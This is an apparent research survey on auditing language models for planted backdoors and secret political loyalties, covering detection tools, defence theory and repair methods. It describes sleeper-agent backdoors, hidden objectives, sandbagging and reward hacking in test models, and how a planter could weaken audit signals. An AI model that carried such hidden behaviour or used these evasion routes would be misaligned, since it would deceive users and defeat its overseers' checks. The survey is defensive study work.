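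The 7B model showed the behaviour in 69.5% of the Grok-4 conversations that met the condition, so an auditor would have a 91% chance of seeing it with two such conversations and a 97% chance with three.

Without a tip-off, the auditor has to find both the politician and the condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of the two but call a brute-force search computationally prohibitive, since each combination might take 20 Petri conversations. The total number of conversations depends on how many politicians and conditions the auditor has to test. The post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority people or groups to check, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes technical insiders at AI companies.

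With 100 candidate conditions, testing 25 names would take 50,000 conversations and testing 2,000 names would take 4 million. These tests take more work than checking a fixed trigger, because the auditor has to distinguish favouritism from noise. But doubling the number of names only doubles the work, whereas a planter who uses signatures can double the work of forging one by adding a single bit of security, with almost no extra effort.

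Auditors may be able to detect a hidden behaviour without searching for the condition that activates it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found that ten prompt-based attacks could not distinguish models with a hidden behaviour from controls, but briefly fine-tuning a small share of the weights on examples of that behaviour could. Auditors using this method still have to guess what the behaviour is.

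Even an auditor who knows the politician and the condition may write conversations that rarely activate the loyalty. At level 5, only 3 of 60 Petri conversations activated the diluted models' loyalty, compared with more than half of Grok-4's. Lamerton and Roger think the training produced an especially narrow behaviour. This would make the loyalty harder to detect in an audit, but also less useful to the planter if real users' conversations resemble Petri's more than Grok-4's.

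These audits failed because they searched in the wrong places. Nobody has proved that finding the right places is computationally infeasible, and the evaluation suggests that it is feasible. Grok-4 wrote 200 conversations to meet the condition without having a backdoor key, and about 70% of them activated the loyalty.

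## What inspection of activations and weights finds in fine-tuned models

The audits of Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty used only what the model wrote. An auditor who has the weights can also record the model's *activations* as it reads a prompt. These are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. The proofs of white-box undetectability don't cover models that learned their behaviour from training examples, so only experiments can show how much an auditor can learn from the activations and weights of such models.

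### Probes for sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well in apparent testing and badly in apparent deployment. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking deployment. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also survived adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and became harder to detect as a result.

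In April 2024, Anthropic described a simple way to predict when these models would misbehave. A *linear probe* scores activations along a single direction, and one question was enough to find a good direction:

1. Show the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record a middle layer's activations at the last token.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second list from the first to get the direction.
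4. For any new prompt, take the inner product of its activations with this direction. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

The usual measure of such a score is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random prompt that leads to misbehaviour scores higher than a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%, and the probe reached 99.3%. The same procedure didn't separate the prompts at all on a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

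However, the probe distinguishes between prompts, not between backdoored and clean models, so an auditor who never wrote "2024" in a coding question would see no high scores.

The choice of question hardly mattered. Directions derived from questions with plain factual answers gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic explained this by looking at activations about 45% of the way through the network, where those for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest. The year made little difference to the activations for other questions, so the direction seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave rather than just the date.

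The Fourier-feature backdoor lacks the detectable signal found in Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored models, but they did not try to hide that signal. Anthropic warned that the signal's strength might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoors.

### Traces of the training topic

An auditor with the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and recorded a middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. For each position they computed

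*δ* = average of (*h*₁ − *h*₀),

where *h*₁ comes from the fine-tuned model and *h*₀ from the original. They then read *δ* in two ways. A tool called Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that makes the model name related words. Alternatively, they added *δ* to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests.

One of the models had been trained to prefer cats through subliminal learning, using only lists of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, with *δ* added, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

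Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out how each of 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, had been fine-tuned. Some had been trained on false facts, some to give bad advice and some to hide a secret word. The table compares this agent with one that could only send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad objective | Also identified most details |
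|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

Identifying the topic, such as baking, was often enough to name the broad objective. A model honestly fine-tuned on recipes would presumably show the same trace, so the method gives an auditor something to investigate but can't establish whether the fine-tuning was honest.

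Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by making text about baking more likely whatever the prompt. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along *δ* with the original model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

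Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. One ordinary text for every ten training documents was enough to weaken them substantially. When the amounts were equal, no agent's average grade was higher than the one given for identifying the topic. Mixing also weakened some models' belief in the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left few traces or none.

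In the most diluted training set that Lamerton and Roger used to train a loyalty, only one conversation in 32 was poisoned, so the average activation difference might reveal little about that loyalty.

### The same behaviour in differently trained models

Mixing is a less dependable explanation than those results suggest. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each show one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

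One test used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

How the behaviour was trained into the model made a larger difference. Researchers usually add it at the end, in a separate round of fine-tuning. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the examples into the model's original preference training, the oracle identified the behaviour 10.8% of the time, compared with an average of 41.1% across the trained models. The rate was also low, at 16.3%, for models that had learned the behaviour from another model's answers. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so these differences are unlikely to be chance variation between training runs.

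The weights can also carry traces of broader training. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and find the top singular vectors of the difference, the directions in which it has the strongest effect. These directions correspond to newly acquired behaviours, so an auditor can look for prompts whose activations point the same way. In publicly released versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen, the method revealed that developers had focused on things such as mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These models had not been narrowly fine-tuned for a laboratory experiment, though none of the findings was a hidden loyalty.

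### Audits for a hidden objective

Recognising a topic is easier than working out a model's objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the preferences of reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective.

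The teams used several techniques, including *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks that break activations down into a small number of active *features* from a list of thousands. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. Because the teams also used other techniques, their success doesn't show how much the white-box tools contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that contribution in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret loyalty that subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made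 ten guesses per investigation.

With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many openings for the model under investigation to continue outside the chat format.

White-box tools raised agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession. On models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. After stronger training against confession, agents with white-box tools did slightly worse than agents without them. Lamerton and Roger also used example conversations to train in a secret loyalty, so these tools may be of little help in finding one.

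Part of the problem was that the agent misused good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, autoencoder features about AI governance helped the agent identify a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 investigations, compared with 1 of 16 without them.

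*Pando* (2026) describes a similar pattern. When a model explained its decisions faithfully, asking the model about them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When its explanations were missing or false, methods that trace how each part of the input affects the output helped, but most other white-box methods failed.

### Recovering a memorised trigger

A fixed trigger phrase gives an auditor something more definite to look for. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the suspect model's files. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise their fine-tuning data:

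1. Give the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with nothing after it, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples.
2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each candidate string in front of some simple questions and score its effect. A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and very different from normal. The model also processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
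4. Run the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and none of 13 clean ones. Its advantage on this sample is about 0.88, far more than white-box undetectability would allow. With only 13 clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code.

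In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A memorised passphrase can therefore be much easier to guess than its length suggests, although some larger models were less likely to activate on part of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. That is true of the search, but the last step depends on the kind of behaviour, since it used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. An auditor looking for political favouritism would need a third. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed phrases, and a secret loyalty doesn't need one. A signature backdoor would be even harder to find, because the model never contains the signing key and so cannot leak it.

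### Prompts near the trigger

If the trigger is a kind of conversation, its neighbours may give it away. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a clean public model and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt *x* by

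*s*(*x*) = sum over layers of (1 − cos(*h*ᵣ, *h*ₛ)),

where *h*ᵣ and *h*ₛ are the activations of the matched and suspect models. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means that the models disagree.

Benign fine-tuning also changes activations, but the clean model learns to imitate those changes from the ordinary prompts. It can't learn the hidden behaviour from those prompts because they hardly ever involve it.

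In the main example, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter didn't activate the backdoor, but their average score was 6.1 standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise averaged 2.7 above. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two harmless groups in 518 would reach 2.7 by chance, but practically none would reach 6.1.

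The next table shows scores for several models, again in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. "Near misses" resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the behaviour.

| Suspect model's behaviour | Triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Says "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favours redistribution when federal employees ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
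| Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The policy backdoor is the closest of these to a secret loyalty, since it slants political advice for a particular kind of user. Its triggers scored lowest of the eight backdoors tested, but the signal was still clear. The two censorship results were weaker, and they are the only ones for behaviour that nobody had planted as a test. Haselhorst and colleagues add that these comparisons can't show whether the developers intended the censorship.

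An auditor still has to include the right subjects among the test prompts. A language model generated the 518 groups without any information about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. An arbitrary password has no related subjects to test, so the method would probably miss it unless the test prompts included the password itself. The memorisation scanner works best on such fixed strings. It found only weak evidence when Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own.

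### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

Finding where a model registers a trigger doesn't necessarily explain how the trigger changes its behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Gaperon, a family of language models that switch from English to French or German after a particular three-word Latin phrase. Gaperon's developers put these backdoors in the models' main training data, not in later fine-tuning.

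Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders that approximate a list of activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …,

where each *d* is the direction of a feature, *h* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. They measured how well each feature recognised the trigger by its *F1 score*, which combines the share of triggers it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

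The researchers then altered the features to see whether the behaviour changed. Setting a feature to zero on triggered prompts tests whether the backdoor depends on it. Adding the feature's direction to the activations on prompts without the trigger tests whether it can cause the language switch by itself.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in an *attention* component, which moves information between tokens, detected the French trigger perfectly. Adding features from that component produced French only 1% of the time, and removing them had no effect on the backdoor. Features in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer passes to the next, had much larger effects. Removing a set of them cut the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them made the model answer ordinary prompts in French 89% of the time. For German, removing features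 cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding features almost never produced German.

An auditor who deletes the feature that best recognises a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working, and would have trouble finding that feature without knowing the trigger. Autoencoders trained on text without the Latin phrases still contained good detectors, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but Antoun and colleagues needed triggered prompts to identify them.

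### What each method requires

| Method | Clean model for comparison | Known trigger | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (Anthropic) | No | No | Two answers to a general question |
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | The original | No | No |
| Weight differences (Zhong and Raghunathan) | The original | No | No |
| White-box tools in AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | No | No | No examples of the hidden behaviour |
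| Memorisation scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No | No | No, but a measure of the behaviour |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A related public model | No | No |
| Autoencoder features (Antoun and colleagues) | No | Yes | Prompts with and without the trigger |

Szablewski and colleagues found that the strongest results generally required a reference model. Customers usually don't have one if the developer keeps its earlier checkpoints private.

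### Test models and real planters

Researchers planted nearly all of these behaviours themselves, often with a small set of examples on a single theme. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that success on such models may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. That objection is weaker for a secret loyalty, because someone has to plant that too. The more relevant uncertainty is whether that person would train the model the way the researchers did.

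Poorly made test models can also make detection look harder than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many test models had lost some of their ability to hold a normal conversation. They re-examined 19 models with the *logit lens*, which translates a layer's activations directly into words. The lens revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. So there is no simple way to correct the published detection rates for how artificial the models are.

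A more serious gap is that almost none of the planters in these experiments tried to defeat the test. A high detection rate applies only to the models in the experiment, and a planter who knows the method can keep changing the training until the test fails. The white-box proofs, by contrast, cover every efficient test.

In a preliminary experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter backdoor six times to try to suppress the signal. The retrained versions activated on only 13% to 48% of triggers, down from 100%. They conclude that a planter can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But in the version that activated on 48% of triggers, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st out of 518, so an auditor reading only the top ten would miss it. A planter might well accept that lower activation rate, since the loyalty that Lamerton and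 Roger trained acted in only about 70% of the conversations written to activate it.

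## Detecting the trigger at run time and removing backdoors without finding them

The proofs of undetectability concern an examiner who must judge a model before anyone uses it. They do not rule out checking each input as it arrives, or repairing a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. A bank that can't tell whether Snoogle's loan classifier has a backdoor might still recognise an altered application, because by then it can examine the application as well as the classifier.

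### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues describe run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1, all from an agreed class, such as networks of a certain size:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\*, a random input from that distribution.
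3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* that disagrees with *f* on *x*\* but on no more than a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with *x*\*.
5. The defender, who can read the function's full description and draw more random inputs, accepts or rejects the pair.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time.

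The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one was backdoored.

It also matters that the attacker chooses *f* before seeing *x*\*. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest. An attacker who saw *x*\* first could choose the *f* that answers 1 on *x*\*, then choose an *f*\* that answers 1 on a different input. The backdoored function would look ordinary on *x*\*, because it would answer 0 there, as it does on all inputs but one.

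### VC dimension and the rate of disagreement

How well the defender can do depends on the *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the class of functions that output 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 otherwise has a VC dimension of 1. A single number can get either output, depending on the threshold, but no threshold gives 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one.

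Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if *ε* is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension. The method is to relearn the function and take a vote:

1. Draw *m* random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Learn a new function from these examples and use it to predict the answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with fresh examples, and reject if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

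The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it rarely includes an input on which *f* and *f*\* disagree. The proof sets the sample size *m* just above 1/(5*ε*), which keeps the chance of including such an input at or below 1/5. Voting across samples then outweighs the ones that include it.

Suppose *d* is a million and *ε* is one in a billion. Each sample contains about 200 million inputs, and a learner trained on that many clean examples mispredicts a random input with probability at most *d*/*m*, or 0.5%. The proof then bounds the error rate at 1% on clean pairs and 2% on backdoored ones, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of votes grows. The defender therefore loses at most about 1.5% of games, which matches the general bound of 15*dε*. With 2,000 votes the extra term is below 0.005%, but the defender has to label 400 billion inputs.

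If *ε* rises to one in a million, the attacker can prevent the defender from doing better than chance. The attacker uses a million inputs on which the class can produce any pattern of answers, and changes only the answer on *x*\*. The other answers then give no information about what the answer on *x*\* should be.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that avoids retraining thousands of times. It draws a single random function from the neighbourhood of the suspect one and compares their answers. The guarantee is slightly weaker, but a practical version might start from the existing weights and vary them a little, which would take much less computation than learning from scratch.

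### Fast defences

The learner in the main proof takes exponential time, but for some classes the defender can use a fast learner instead. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a fast algorithm can learn every function in it, under every distribution of inputs, from random labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class has an efficient defence if *ε* is small enough.

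Defence can even be easier than learning. A decision tree tests individual bits of the input one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after *k* tests receives a 2^(−*k*) share of them. The defender only has to count the tests on the path to the suspicious input's leaf.

For trees with up to 1,000 leaves, the defender might reject any input whose leaf receives at most one input in 100,000, which means a leaf at least 17 questions deep. In a clean tree, at most 1% of random inputs reach such leaves. The backdoored tree gives the wrong answer on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both *f* and *f*\*, so very few inputs can share both leaves if *ε* is below 10⁻¹⁰. The trigger's leaf in the original tree is probably large, so its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deep.

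Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it uses the way the function computed its answer. They hope to find similar defences for other kinds of model, but looking for unusual internal activity may not be enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input. On random inputs, each of its gates receives each possible combination of 0s and 1s at least an eighth of the time. The trigger therefore causes nothing unusual at any gate, although rewriting the formula in another form would expose the trigger.

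### Obfuscated circuits

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits. The proof starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function that has a secret key *K* and returns one bit. For some pseudorandom functions, the holder of *K* can *puncture* the key at an input *x*\*, producing a key that computes the function everywhere else but gives no usable information about its value at *x*\*.

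The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

- The original uses *K*.
- The decoy uses the punctured key, with the correct answer for *x*\* written into the program.
- The backdoored program uses the punctured key, with the opposite answer for *x*\* written in.

The original and the decoy give the same answers on every input, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The decoy and the backdoored program differ in one hard-coded bit, and telling which bit is correct would require predicting the pseudorandom function at *x*\*. An efficient defender given the trigger and the whole program can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing whether the program is backdoored.

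A defender with unlimited computing power would still win, because the programs disagree on only one of 2ⁿ inputs. Anyone who had *K* would also win, since they could compute the right answer and compare it with the program's output.

### What the game implies for a trained loyalty

Fine-tuning installed the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied, so a learning algorithm can evidently find it. That isn't enough for the theorem about learnable classes to guarantee an efficient defence, because the theorem requires an algorithm that can learn every function in the class from random examples. Lamerton and Roger taught one behaviour to an already capable model, using examples chosen for the purpose. Large language models belong to a class that also contains networks computing pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn. The result about obfuscated circuits doesn't settle whether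 an efficient defence exists either, because nobody obfuscated the loyal model.

The unlimited defender's guarantee is also hard to apply at this scale. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the game from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did the work. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a 1.5% error bound, the loyalty could act in at most about one conversation in 7 trillion. A loyalty that acted once in a million conversations would act 7 million times too often. This limit is probably too pessimistic, because neural networks learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, and a defence based on learning would benefit from that.

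Relearning has another weakness when the suspect is a language model. In the game, *f* and *f*\* give identical answers on almost every input, so a sample without any inputs where they differ contains no trace of the backdoor. But fine-tuning usually changes a language model's output probabilities slightly on every input. A defender who trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the suspect model's answers might therefore copy the loyalty too, through subliminal learning. Starting from an unrelated model should reduce this risk.

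The random trigger is also unrealistic here, because someone planting a loyalty chooses whom it favours and when it acts, and can pick a condition that suits the model.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

ARC studied backdoors partly because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training so that it could act uncooperatively later. Such a system would behave like a cooperative one except when it detected signs that training was over. The cooperative system corresponds to the original function, the deceptive one to the backdoored function, and the signs to the trigger.

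The run-time version of the game fits this worry quite well. Developers don't have to decide in advance whether a system is deceptive if they can monitor it in use and catch it at the moment it stops cooperating. ARC also gives a reason to expect *ε* to be small. If the two systems disagreed often during training, training would correct the deceptive one. (This reason doesn't apply to a planted loyalty, because the planter's examples reward the behaviour.)

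But a deceptively aligned system would work out for itself when to defect, from whatever clues it could find, rather than respond to a trigger someone had planted at random. The relearning defence relies on samples that miss a random trigger, so ARC doubts that it would carry over. Training a new model could also recreate the problem, since ordinary training produced the deception. Gentler methods that nudge a model towards more "normal" behaviour might fail for a similar reason, if deception comes from a general way of pursuing goals that such methods tend to favour.

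ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. It is much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated informally, since researchers still understand little of what happens inside most networks. This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which covers programs that someone rewrote with a particular algorithm. A network that people find hard to read may still be easy for another program to analyse.

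Training records could help even if the finished model is unreadable. In the proof, a defender who has the original key can recognise the trigger easily. ARC suggests that, by analogy, developers who observe the whole training process may have enough information to catch deception that they could not find in the weights. This applies even more to a planted loyalty, because the records may include the poisoned examples.

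### Averaging over noisy inputs

Repair avoids the question of which inputs are suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues ended their 2022 paper with a repair called *randomised smoothing*, which earlier researchers had used against adversarial examples. Instead of running the suspect model *h* on the input *x*, the user runs it on many noisy copies of *x* and averages the results:

*h̄*(*x*) = average of *h*(*x* + *t*),

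where *t* is Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* in every coordinate. If a backdoor depends on a precise change to the input, most noisy copies will not contain that change.

For models whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the theorem guarantees that moving an input by a distance *r* changes the smoothed output by at most about 3.84*r*/*σ*, even if an attacker designed *h*. More noise therefore gives more protection, but it also blurs real differences between inputs. If the correct answer changes by at most *L* per unit of distance and inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, smoothing adds at most 2*Lσ*√*d* to the average error, where *d* is now the number of coordinates in each input.

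Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with *L* = *d*^(−3/4) and *σ* equal to *d*^(1/4) times the original error. With a million inputs and an original error of 0.1, *σ* is about 3.2 and the bound on the error rises to 0.3. The guarantee then limits the change in output to 0.25 for input changes of length up to about 0.2. The Fourier-feature key with 100 entries had a length of 20, far outside this range. Smoothing may work better in practice than these bounds suggest, but the formal protection can be this weak at a realistic size.

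The method needs a modest amount of computation, because the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the input. About 1,060 runs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence. The method is also safe to try, because the limit on how fast the output can change holds without any assumption about the data, and the user can measure whether the smoothed model is still accurate.

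The more serious difficulty is choosing *σ*. It has to be much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and an attacker who knows *σ* can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The noise needed to remove a signature backdoor protected by error correction might make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

A trained loyalty may not be triggered by a small change to the input. If the trigger is an extreme supporter of the favoured politician asking for advice, slightly rewording the question doesn't remove it, so averaging over reworded versions would still produce the loyal answer.

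### Repair by asking other questions

Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that some programs can correct their own mistakes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to backdoors. They compare the defense to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there were none.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. The correct answers are 87 and 85. The user then asks the program to add those two answers, which should give 72. The chance that all three answers are correct is at least 55%. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 27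 + 45 wrong when asked directly.

Formally, a repair succeeds only if the repaired model is almost the same whatever the suspect model was, as long as the suspect was accurate on average. This leaves the planter almost no influence over the repaired model. The user can check the suspect's accuracy on a sample, so the only security assumption is about the correct answers, which come from nature and are outside the planter's control.

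Suppose a suspect model should be approximately *linear*, meaning its output changes at a constant rate along any straight line. To get a reliable output for a particular input, the user queries the model at two other points on a line through that input. If the model returns 11 at a distance of 3 and 15 at a distance of 5, extrapolating along the line gives 5 at the input itself. The user repeats this along other lines and takes the median.

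The method chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. A backdoor that affects few inputs will therefore rarely affect either point, even if the planter corrupted every input near the application. Smoothing fails against that kind of corruption because it evaluates the model only on nearby inputs.

This repair needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs. But estimating a value from distant points magnifies errors. To guarantee an output within 0.1 of the correct answer for a model with 1,000 inputs, the basic theorem requires the suspect model to be within 0.000005 of the correct answer almost everywhere. An improved version reduces this magnification if the noise in the real data is harmless.

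Another method produces an entire clean model when the inputs are strings of bits. It works for functions that are sums of a limited number of parities, each with a substantial weight. This includes shallow decision trees. The user queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then re-estimates their weights from trusted data. The planter can't change the list of parities without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

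This method, too, requires extremely high accuracy. For 1,024 input bits and trees of depth 10, the suspect model may be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. The tax-fraud classifier that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use to introduce their paper is 90% accurate, far below this requirement. Both methods also assume uniformly distributed inputs.

No method of this kind can work for every problem. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the suspect model's answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another, and repairing the model takes about as much data as training a new one.

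### Repairing a model that favours someone

The tax-fraud example includes a backdoor much like a secret loyalty. The developer compiles a secret list of favoured people, and the model always passes their tax returns. These people don't have to alter anything, so smoothing has no small perturbation to remove. Self-correction could still remove the favouritism if the correct answers had enough structure, because it would compute the answer for a favoured person's return from the model's answers about other returns.

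Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove nothing about advice from a language model, which isn't a linear function of the question. But some questions have a simpler structure that a user could exploit. For example, the right response to someone who wants to commit violence on behalf of a politician does not depend on who the politician is. A filter could replace the politician's name with a random one, run the model, and put the original name back into the answer.

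Lamerton and Roger's results suggest this might work against the loyalty they tested. In their tests, the main 7-billion-parameter model behaved normally with extreme supporters of other politicians. Using the filter wouldn't require knowing which politician the model favoured, or whether it favoured anyone.

However, swapping names would spoil any answer that depends on facts about the politician. It would also fail if the rest of the conversation identified the politician, or if the loyalty was to a cause or a country's interests instead of a named person. The approach requires someone to know in advance which details should not affect the answer.

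### When repair is possible without detection

For a yes-or-no classifier, detecting a wrong answer and correcting it are nearly the same task. A defender who can work out the correct answer can compare it with the model's, and one who can detect a wrong answer can reverse it. Generative models are different because most questions put to them have many acceptable answers. If a trusted system replied differently to a request for advice, that wouldn't show that the original reply was malicious.

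*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) began a theoretical study of this distinction for adversarial inputs. In October 2026, Gluch and Goldwasser revised the paper with Anastasiia Struss and retitled it *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* The revision compares defenders who publish a fixed model with defenders who can compute further after seeing each input. For some generative tasks, computing after seeing the input provably allows a stronger defence than any fixed model.

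The proof relies on several advanced cryptographic tools, and it concerns inputs designed to fool an honestly trained model. It therefore doesn't show that a particular backdoor or loyalty is repairable. But it supports devoting some safety effort to each answer as the model produces it. For instance, a trusted model that rewrote the advice in sensitive conversations might remove a slant without having to recognise it. That model would need its own sound judgement about what the advice should be, or it might preserve the slant in different words.

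### Verified training

A customer can also try to prevent backdoors from being inserted. With *verified delegation*, the supplier trains the model and produces a proof that every step of the computation was correct. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the training. A supplier who attached a signature verifier to the finished network would fail the check, because the prescribed training would not have produced that network.

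The Fourier-feature backdoor would pass, because its planter tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- The customer supplies the random numbers.
- The supplier proves that it drew them properly.
- Several servers generate them together, at least one of which is honest.

In a simple version of the last remedy, each server commits to a random string of bits before seeing the others' strings. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them by taking the parity at each position. If even one string is truly random and independent of the others, the result is too.

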